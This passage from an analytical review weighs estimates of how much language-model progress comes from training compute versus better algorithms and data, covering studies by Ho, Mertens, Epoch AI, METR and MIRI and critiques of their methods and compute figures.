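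All the speedrun entries use the same data, but the savings that Ho and colleagues measured come from both better methods and better training text. Gundlach cites Andrej Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The largest version matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, after fewer than 30 billion tokens instead of about 100 billion. The smallest version needed fewer than 10 billion. But the original GPT-2 was trained on the same text many times. The size of the data effect also depends on the test, and FineWeb-Edu may happen to suit HellaSwag. Allowing for this, Gundlach guesses that better text of the same length saves a factor of 2 to 4.

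Adding the broader benefits of having more text, repeating it less and choosing better how much to use would raise the total gain for small models between 2019 and 2026 from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year. Data and its use would then make up about 40 percent of the gain on a log scale.

The benefit of better data may also depend on scale. Gundlach calls data one of the clearest examples of a scale-dependent innovation. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at low compute but became harmful with enough compute. A saving measured in small models therefore can't be assumed to hold in large ones.

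Anson Ho proposed the term "software progress" in Epoch AI's newsletter, partly because "algorithmic progress" obscures these contributions. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have broadly similar designs. At Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, which seems too large a gain to come from design changes alone. Over the same period, developers moved from training on lightly filtered web pages to using processed and synthetic text (text written by other models), and companies spend billions of dollars on data.

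One of Ho's examples is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so part of the apparent software gain came from compute. The 60 to 95 percent range largely avoids this problem because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. Ho remains unsure how much of the software gain is explained by data, since other studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

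Attributing part of the remainder to data quality instead of algorithms doesn't change compute's share, unless the compute used to produce the data goes uncounted.

### Byrnes's objection and the replies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of Ho and colleagues' method. Byrnes believes that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have brought less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. The rest of the measured rate comes from using the same two inventions at ever larger scale. (Byrnes wrote the post quickly and disclaims any expertise in training language models.)

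Byrnes checked this account against nanochat, a 2026 model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about 1/600 of the cost. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, more efficient use of the hardware by 2.5 and better data by 8. These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible.

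One commenter doubted that the method makes the mistake Byrnes describes, because Ho and colleagues' sample includes many models from after 2018 with different dates and budgets. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress among them. The reply is right in principle and weakens the claim that the rate is mostly an artefact. But compute and date rise together in the sample, and the preferred formula uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so some of a growing transformer advantage could still be counted in the year effect. In the final version of the study, a formula with separate exponents for transformers predicts held-out results slightly better, which is modest evidence for Byrnes's view.

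Another commenter listed 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including an optimiser called Muon that may double efficiency. A member of Gundlach's team answered that these fall outside the study period, which ends in 2023. The list is therefore a stronger objection to applying Byrnes's figure of 30 percent a year to current models than to the historical reconstruction.

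The commenters also disagreed about data. Byrnes says that better training data hardly improves perplexity on a fixed text, so it can't explain much of Ho and colleagues' estimate. But in one comparison that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other good sources to a model's training text cut its WikiText perplexity by 32 percent. Another reader argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it. On that view, data and algorithms can't be fully separated, which supports a combined term such as "software progress".

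### Does scale dependence raise compute's share?

Whether gains depend on scale matters if the question is how much would have improved without more compute. Forethought points out that the 21,400-fold gain along the compute frontier shrinks to 155-fold if training compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought spreads the smaller gain over the eight years from 2017 and gets a doubling time of about 13 months. Gundlach spreads the same gain over the eleven years from 2012, which gives 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling time of about 18 months.

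If compute doubles every six months and algorithmic efficiency every 18 months, compute's log share of progress is 75 percent. With the first version's rate of algorithmic progress along the frontier, 2.23-fold a year, the share is 63 percent. Both figures describe the same methods, but the higher one includes the extra benefit that transformers bring at scale, which is counted under algorithms in the lower one.

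The invented example makes the choice clearer. Suppose developers move from the old method at 10^15 FLOP to the new method at 10^21.

| Way of dividing the credit | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Log share, with effective compute measured in the old method's FLOP | 67% | 33% |
| Shapley share of the fall in the logarithm of avoidable loss | 83% | 17% |
| Log share, with effective compute measured in the new method's FLOP | 100% | 0% |

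All three rows follow from the same two formulas, so more data or better experiments couldn't show which one is right. The extra compute alone would have delivered two-thirds of the improvement on this scale, and the new method alone would have delivered none of it. The remaining third required both, so it can't be credited to just one of them.

Scale dependence makes compute more important as a cause, but it also means that there is no single correct way to split progress between compute and algorithms. The real range is narrower than in the example because transformers already beat LSTMs in small models. Shares of 63 percent and 75 percent can both be right if each comes with its reference method and level of compute.

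## Comparing models released in the same years: the 809-model study

The language-model estimates so far cover about a decade and include the one-off switch to transformers. Mertens and colleagues studied a shorter period, October 2022 to March 2025, when nearly all language models were already transformers. They asked why some models score higher than others, and whether leading developers have a "secret sauce" of methods that competitors lack. They concluded that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, but much less among ordinary models.

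### The regression

Mertens and colleagues measured performance by scores on the MMLU-Pro exam, corrected so that random guessing earns zero. They fitted this formula to 809 models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute. The left side is the score in log odds, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log odds, which would raise a score from 30 percent to about 49 percent.

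The period effect measures shared algorithmic progress, the gain that all developers made between one period and the next. The three periods start in October 2022, October 2023 and July 2024. The developer effect measures how much better a company's models do than small developers' models with the same compute and release date. Ten major developers each have their own effect, and the rest fall into three groups by size. The model effect is the part of a model's performance that compute, period and developer don't explain.

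Dividing any of these effects by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The effect for the last period is 0.692, so shared progress since the first period was equivalent to using 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

The formula of Ho and colleagues has no developer effects. Including them partly answers Whitfill's objection about selection, because a lasting link between a company's budget and the quality of its methods no longer distorts the estimate for compute. Selection can still distort the estimate if a company spends more on whichever of its own projects looks most promising.

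Most of the scores come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which tested more than 4,000 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) in the same way. The researchers collected the number of training tokens by hand and calculated compute as 6ND. Many of the models are fine-tuned versions of others, and for these the researchers used the original model's token count. Because 770 of the leaderboard entries come from only 211 base models, the sample contains far fewer than 809 independent training runs.

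### How the variation divides

The researchers used the Shapley method to divide the variation in scores among its sources. The table gives the results for all models and for models from the major developers alone. The figures for shared progress are what remains after subtracting the other published percentages from 100%.

| Sample | Compute | Shared progress | Developer | Model effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
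| All 809 models | 32% | 3% | 18% | 47% |
| 122 models from major developers | 45% | 5% | 14% | 36% |

Shared progress was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, but it explains only 3 percent of the variation because the models differ far more in compute than in release date. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. That difference is worth about 2.5 in log odds, compared with 0.7 for shared progress. If every developer had used the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the variation, however much it improves a model.

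The 7.5-fold gain has a 95 percent interval of roughly 3.6 to 16, calculated from the published standard error while holding the benefit of compute fixed. The estimate also depends on the sample, since the same calculation gives about 2-fold for the major developers' models and about 50-fold for the half of those models with the most compute. All of the gain appears between the first and second periods. The effect for the second period is 0.702, slightly higher than for the third, so the study gives little support for a steady yearly rate.

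Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of compute grew over time, as it might if newer methods worked better at scale. The estimated benefit was about 25 percent higher in the last period than in the first, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

### What the 80 to 90 percent is a share of

People have described the frontier result in several ways. In their abstract, Mertens and colleagues apply the percentage to "performance differences". MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview page from their research group, applies it to "performance". Robotics and Automation News (2026) presented the study as explaining why language models have improved rapidly.

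The range comes from just two models, the top scorers of the first and last periods. Compute's share was 77 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each model, the researchers added up the terms of the formula and calculated how much of the total came from compute. The result depends on the starting point for compute, which they don't state. Starting from about 10^18 FLOP, roughly twice what AlexNet used in 2012, reproduces both published figures. The table uses that starting point to reconstruct the calculation in log odds.

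| | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^18 FLOP | 4.7 (77%) | 7.6 (88%) |
| Shared progress since the first period | 0 | 0.7 (8%) |
| Developer effect | 0.5 (9%) | 0.8 (9%) |
| Model effect | 0.9 (14%) | −0.5 (−5%) |
| Total | 6.1 | 8.6 |

So each percentage describes the gap between a real model and a hypothetical tiny model that a small developer might have trained in early 2023. Choosing a different starting point would change the percentages for the same real models. With a starting point of 10^22 FLOP, compute's share would be 52 percent for Llama 2 70B and 81 percent for GPT-4.5.

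Even a share of the gap between two real models from the same year is weak evidence about improvement over time. Suppose that in early 2023 one company trains a model with 10^23 FLOP, and another trains one with 10^25 FLOP and slightly better methods, worth 0.2 in log odds. In late 2024 each company trains a new model with the same compute it used before, using the shared progress that the study measured.

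| Invented model | Early 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 10^23 FLOP | 18% | 31% |
| Large, 10^25 FLOP | 57% | 73% |

The gap between the two models is 1.78 in log odds in both years. The hundredfold difference in compute accounts for 1.58 of this, or 89 percent. But compute contributed nothing to the improvement from 2023 to 2024, because neither company used more of it. Shared algorithmic progress raised both models' scores by the same amount, so the gap didn't change.

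Developers did use more compute over time, and the study separately calculates how much this contributed to the improvement in scores. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or 2.5 in log odds. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while effects specific to individual models subtracted 1.3. Compute alone therefore accounts for about 115 percent of the improvement. This share is above 100 percent because GPT-4.5 did worse than the formula predicts for an OpenAI model of its size and date.

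This 115 percent is the figure to compare with shares of progress from other studies, such as the 60 to 95 percent that Ho and colleagues attribute to scaling. It depends heavily on the two models used as endpoints.

### Are the two frontier models the right ones?

Llama 2 70B was the best model in the sample's first period, but OpenAI had already released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 26 times the study's figure for Llama 2 70B. Starting from a weaker and much smaller model makes the growth in compute at the frontier look larger than it was. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

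The figure for GPT-4.5 is an even bigger problem. OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size when it was released (Fortune, 2025). The study puts its training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Epoch AI's estimate is about 60 times lower, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, though Epoch rates this as imprecise.

The study's figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is almost certainly too high, probably by a factor of 7 or more, because it exceeds what the hardware could have done. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. At the top of both ranges, with every chip running at full speed throughout, the total is 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. At a more realistic 30 to 40 percent of full speed, the ranges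 give roughly 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The next table shows how compute's role changes with the estimate for GPT-4.5, if the regression's other numbers stay the same.

| Training compute of GPT-4.5 | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Share of GPT-4.5's performance | Share of the improvement since Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (the study) | 5,000-fold | 88% | 115% |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP (within the hardware range) | 380-fold | 78% | 80% |
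| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP (Epoch AI) | 80-fold | 72% | 59% |

Compute remains the largest contributor in every row, but "80 to 90 percent" no longer describes the result well.

#### Where the estimates for closed models come from

The study takes parameter and token counts for 49 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a site run by the analyst Alan D. Thompson (not the Neil Thompson who co-wrote the study). Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the counts are estimates but accept them in order to include the leading models.

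In describing the method, Alan D. Thompson (2026) says that a listed size of 2 trillion parameters means a real range of about 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion. The token estimate starts from the parameter estimate, so an error in the parameter count tends to carry over to the token count. If both listed counts are twice the real figures, the compute estimate is four times too high.

The method also uses jumps in benchmark scores between model generations, including scores on MMLU-Pro. This makes the regression partly circular, because a high score can raise the compute estimate that the regression then uses to explain that score. Epoch AI's estimates for several closed models have the same weakness.

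Some of Thompson's estimates have held up well. Thompson put xAI's Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters months before the company confirmed it. Thompson's current figures for GPT-4o imply 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, reasonably close to Epoch AI's 3.8 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4.5 seems unusually bad, but the 88 percent figure comes from that model.

#### The result without the estimated models

Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai data, and the top model of the last period became DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 percent. Compute contributed 1.5 in log odds to the improvement since Llama 2 70B. The scores imply a total improvement of 1.8, which makes compute's share about 80 percent. (The appendix prints a total of 2.5, apparently carried over from GPT-4.5, and the listed parts add up to only 1.2.)

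The study's training compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, has a different problem. It appears to count all the model's parameters, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its training compute depends on the active parameters (the ones used for each token). The *Models Table* on LifeArchitect.ai lists 685 billion parameters in total, while Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

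Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-sixteenth of the study's figure for V3. That estimate should be roughly right for V3 too, because the extra training for R1 cost only $294,000, compared with about $5 million for V3, according to Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025*. If V3 used that much compute, it used only five times as much as Llama 2 70B, and compute explains about 30 percent of the improvement.

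The 30 percent is only a rough estimate, because refitting the regression with corrected compute for every mixture-of-experts model would also change the 0.789. But changing one model's compute lowers the share from 80 to 30 percent, so the frontier result is much less secure than you would expect from a sample of 809 models.

The choice of exam affects the results less. When the researchers used MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share for the top model was 75 percent in the first period and 73 percent in the last. Shared progress was equivalent to 11 times more compute instead of 7.5. This check covers 785 models and uses much of the same compute data.

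### Smaller models and differences between developers

Away from the frontier, the study tracks the smallest model that can reach a fixed score. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and the difference between the two developers contributed about equally to this drop. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

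The next table converts the developer effects into multiples of compute. A value of 10 means that the company's models perform as well as small developers' models trained with ten times as much compute. The intervals were calculated for this report from the published standard errors, again with the benefit of compute held fixed.

| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers | 95% interval |
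|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| 01-AI | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The data can't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI used compute more or less efficiently than small developers. These companies trained very large models, so the estimates for them depend on how far the benefit of compute extends beyond the range of most models in the sample. DeepSeek's figure is probably low partly because its compute was overcounted.

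Even the narrow intervals for Nvidia and Microsoft deserve caution. The study's standard errors allow for similarities among models from the same developer. When an effect belongs to a single developer, this method largely ignores the scatter among that developer's own models, which is large. After allowing for date and developer, being at the 90th percentile of efficiency rather than the 10th is equivalent to having 41 times the compute.

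The developer effects also don't carry over from small models to large ones. Nvidia appears to be the baseline in the regression for the larger half of the major developers' models. Taken literally, the coefficients mean that other companies used compute between 22,000 and a million times more efficiently than Nvidia, which ranks first in the full sample. No real difference in methods could be that large. The study is good evidence that models with the same compute differ a lot and that some of this difference is associated with the developer, but its ranking of companies is unreliable.

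### Distillation and post-training

Part of what the study calls a developer's advantage may be compute that the formula omits. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible ingredients of the secret sauce. When a small model is trained on a larger model's outputs, the formula includes the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train its teacher.

Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold reduction, is an example. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Its 10^21.4 FLOP corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens, so the figure evidently leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Only a company that already has a suitable large model would get the 50-fold reduction.

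How much compute distillation saves in general is unclear. After comparing several cases, Epoch AI guessed that it can cut the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, and by much more on particular tests. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that distillation is the main reason small models now reach a quality that used to require bigger ones. If so, some of the progress in models below the frontier depends on compute used for frontier models.

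Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the study. Epoch AI's essay, which doesn't mention it, similarly concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can keep up at the frontier, and that better efficiency probably can't make up for having ten times less compute. This conclusion is about companies competing at the same time, so algorithms could still have produced large gains that all of them shared.

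More compute doesn't always make a model better than others released around the same time, though. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in the Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

The study excludes ten reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, because the data don't include the compute used while answering. When the researchers added these models, compute's share of frontier progress fell but remained the largest. Reasoning models became much more important after March 2025, when the sample ends. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods behind them can cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold, and that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less total training compute.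 The 88 percent for GPT-4.5 may therefore not hold for its successors.

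## Estimates from recent benchmark indexes and task lengths

Newer estimates replace perplexity with broader measures: an index built from 38 benchmarks, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the price of reaching a given score. They also include reasoning models. Their central values for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3-fold to 57-fold. The highest figures describe how efficiently later models can match an older one. The main estimates for progress at the frontier are 3.5-fold and 6-fold a year, which would make compute responsible for roughly half of recent progress on a log scale.

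### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, released in December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their main analysis covers 2023 to November 2025. They fitted this formula:

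score = S(α × (C − D))

S is the same S-shaped curve as in the vision study. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On the resulting scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Among models that set new records, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

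The capability scores use no information about dates or compute. To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers related them to training compute, F, in a separate step:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Models in a family share the same methods, so their capabilities differ mainly because of compute. This largely avoids the problem that newer models also tend to be larger.

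The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds 0.39 units of capability. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore:

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The researchers reported this as a rate and gave no compute share, but their numbers imply a share of about 46 percent. Better algorithms and data supplied about 0.297 of the 0.55 units gained each year, or 54 percent, and compute supplied the rest. The two contributions add up on this scale, so the log share and the Shapley share are the same. The split is approximate because the 0.55 figure includes models with unknown training compute and the 0.297 figure doesn't.

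#### How much the result depends on k

The three families give very different values for k, and the rate of progress is highly sensitive to k. The next table shows the results for record-setting models.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
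| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |

If extra compute helps less, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it, so they gave a range of 1- to 50-fold around their central estimate of 6-fold.

The last row has the narrowest interval, but it probably understates algorithmic progress because models with more compute also tend to use better methods. The researchers also ran a regression that estimates the effects of compute and release date together. It gave a 20-fold gain a year, with an interval of 7 to 40, but it has the same difficulty separating the two effects.

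The estimate also depends on which models are included. The 6-fold gain is for models that set capability records, some of them mainly by using a lot of compute. For the models with the highest algorithmic quality at each date, the central estimate is 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

As a direct check, the researchers took narrow bands of capability and measured how quickly the compute needed to reach each band fell. The median decline was about 10-fold a year, but two bands that overlap by two-thirds gave 300-fold and 10-fold. The method can also exaggerate progress when it compares models released close together. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, the total would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold.

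Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter gives a less extreme example. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, an older version of the MMLU-Pro exam. Comparing this improvement with the effect of compute on earlier GPT models gives a 2- to 5-fold gain in compute efficiency per year.

### Inferring progress from the length of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

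Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this trend to estimate algorithmic progress. They first asked how much compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same. Comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they found an elasticity of 0.454, which means that ten times more compute makes the horizon 10^0.454, or 2.8, times as long. Progress in algorithms is then whatever the growth in compute leaves unexplained:

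growth of efficiency = growth of horizon / 0.454 − growth of compute

All three growth rates are in natural-log units. A seven-month doubling time equals growth of 1.19 units a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62 units a year for effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 1.265 units, or 3.5-fold a year. That leaves about 1.35 units for training compute, or 3.9-fold a year. They estimated the trends from the non-Chinese models in METR's data for which Epoch AI has training compute estimates.

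The 95 percent interval for algorithmic progress is 0.667 to 3.614 units, or 1.9- to 37-fold a year. It is wide partly because the calculation divides by the elasticity. With the same trends, an elasticity of 0.35 would give a gain of nearly 8-fold a year, and one of 0.6 would give less than 2-fold.

The elasticity estimate comes from only two model families. The researchers also inferred most of these models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. A straight line fits the results fairly well, though the benefit of compute seems to level off for the largest models. If it does, the elasticity at the frontier is lower than estimated, and algorithms improved faster than 3.5-fold a year.

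The estimate is close to Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold a year, and it includes some post-training gains that their study excludes. But an interval as wide as 1.9 to 37 would be consistent with most published rates, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

#### What would happen if compute grew more slowly

By Whitfill and colleagues' figures, compute accounts for about half the growth in effective compute. In their forecasting model, halving the growth rate of compute slows progress by half, rather than by the quarter that this share alone would suggest.

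This is because they assume, like some commenters on the vision study, that finding better algorithms takes experimental compute, so algorithmic progress slows down too. Adding human researchers' work to the model only reduces the slowdown from 50 to about 45 percent. However, the strong dependence on experiments is an assumption, and the data don't test it against an alternative in which researchers matter more.

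### Inferring progress from falling prices

Another approach is to track the price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). The token counts matter because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it writes very long answers.

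They estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell. To limit the effect of changing profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which many companies can compete to offer. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 4.6-fold a year. They attributed a factor of 1.43 to cheaper hardware, which leaves 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate for mathematics was almost the same, 3.3-fold. Too few open models had software scores to make the same estimate for software.

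The hardware adjustment assumes that costs fall by 30 percent a year. If performance per dollar rises by 30 percent instead, as in the title of the Epoch AI page that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the factor is 1.3 and the algorithmic gain on GPQA Diamond is 3.5-fold. The choice of models makes a much bigger difference. With all open-weight models included, the hardware-adjusted factor on GPQA Diamond is only 0.85 a year, which would mean that efficiency fell slightly. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many of those models weren't built to reach a given score on these tests cheaply. That is plausible, but the 3-fold gain then describes the models that were cheapest for their score at each date, not a typical model.

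This figure also measures how much cheaper models became to run, while estimating compute's share of progress requires knowing how much cheaper they became to train. The two can move in opposite directions, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller network on much more text, which may take extra training compute. So the close match with the 2.8-fold gain in pre-training efficiency doesn't show that both studies measured the same thing.

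### Catching up with an earlier model

Estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher when they measure how soon a later model matches an earlier one with less training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, does this for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and took most of the compute estimates from Epoch AI.

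For index scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, Scher found the first model to reach each score and every later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that score. The median reduction across the scores was 16-fold, and an average using Scher's own weights was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60 in the title. The compute needed would halve about every three months at the median rate and every two months at the higher one.

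Most of the gap between the median (16-fold a year) and the weighted average (57-fold) comes from one index score. At a score of 45, the slope implies a gain of 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that score, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold while the median does not change, so the median is the better summary of these data.

#### The objection about Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3

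One critic argued that the result came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Meta and xAI were widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute on them to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, a competitor with ordinary methods can match it with much less compute, even if methods haven't improved in the meantime. For example, about a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same index score with far less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

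Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell considerably, from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main cause. Even without Grok 3, the slope at a score of 45 is more than 3,000-fold a year, so Grok 3 alone doesn't explain the problem with that score.

The critic's broader point still holds despite the reply. Catching up with an inefficient model is different from catching up with the most efficient one, and a single average rate doesn't accurately describe either. Missing data is also a problem. OpenAI's o1 would probably have reached Grok 3's score first, but Scher left it out because there was no good estimate of its training compute.

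Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold. Scher expected the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic expected it to fall nearly 13-fold. They agreed that catch-up is much faster than 3-fold a year and disagreed mainly about how far to trust the higher estimates.

#### Why catch-up is faster

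Distillation is one likely reason, since the compute count for a distilled model leaves out the larger model it learned from. Scher included distilled models because anyone trying to catch up can use this method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded them from its main estimate. Including them lowered the gain from 6-fold to 5-fold, but this result is weak evidence about catch-up because distilled models rarely set capability records.

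Newer models also generate more text before they answer. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model released seven and a half months later. The newer model did better with one-eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a 46-fold gain over a year. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and running it on them cost about 11 times as much at Scher's preferred prices. The extra compute needed to use the model therefore offset some of the saving in training compute.

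Measurement problems can also inflate catch-up rates. The method selects whichever model appears to have used the least compute, so it tends to pick models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold because of a few wrong entries. Developers may also have tuned later models for the tests in the index, some of which didn't exist when the older models came out.

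### The shares these rates imply

The table shows the results of applying the log-share formula to the rates, assuming training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The ranges in the last column reflect only each study's interval or range for algorithmic progress.

| Estimate | What it describes | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.4 to 130) | 58% (22–79%) |
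| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Running open models | 3-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | 56% (42–77%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Task lengths | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) | 53% (28–68%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability records | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 44% (27–100%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most efficient models | 9-fold (3 to 40) | 39% (28–56%) |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up | 16-fold | 34% |
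| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up | 57-fold | 26% |

The 26 percent figure isn't a valid share of progress at the frontier, because the formula multiplies growth in compute by the gain in efficiency, and both have to apply to the same models. The 4.1-fold growth is for the largest training runs, while the 57-fold gain is for smaller models reaching scores that larger ones had already reached.

In a note to Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho uses distillation to explain why the two can't be multiplied. Suppose the best model in the world used 10^25 FLOP, and a developer distils it into an equally good model with 10^24, a tenfold saving. A developer who spends 10^25 FLOP on distillation still doesn't get a model equivalent to 10^26, because there is no better model to learn from.

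The capability index can be used to check roughly whether efficiency at the frontier improved 57-fold a year. If it had, while compute grew 4.1-fold, effective compute would have grown 234-fold a year. With the average k of 0.168, capability would have risen by 0.92 units a year, well above the observed 0.55. The check isn't conclusive, because the low k from Llama 3.1 would give 0.65, just inside the interval for the observed rate.

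The growth rate of compute is also uncertain. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so their compute grew at most 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, compute's log share would be at most 29 percent with a 3-fold algorithmic gain and at most 20 percent with a 6-fold gain. The 4.1-fold figure describes the longer trend, so the shares in the table apply better to a period of several years than to a comparison of two recent models.

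### Reinforcement learning and compute used while answering

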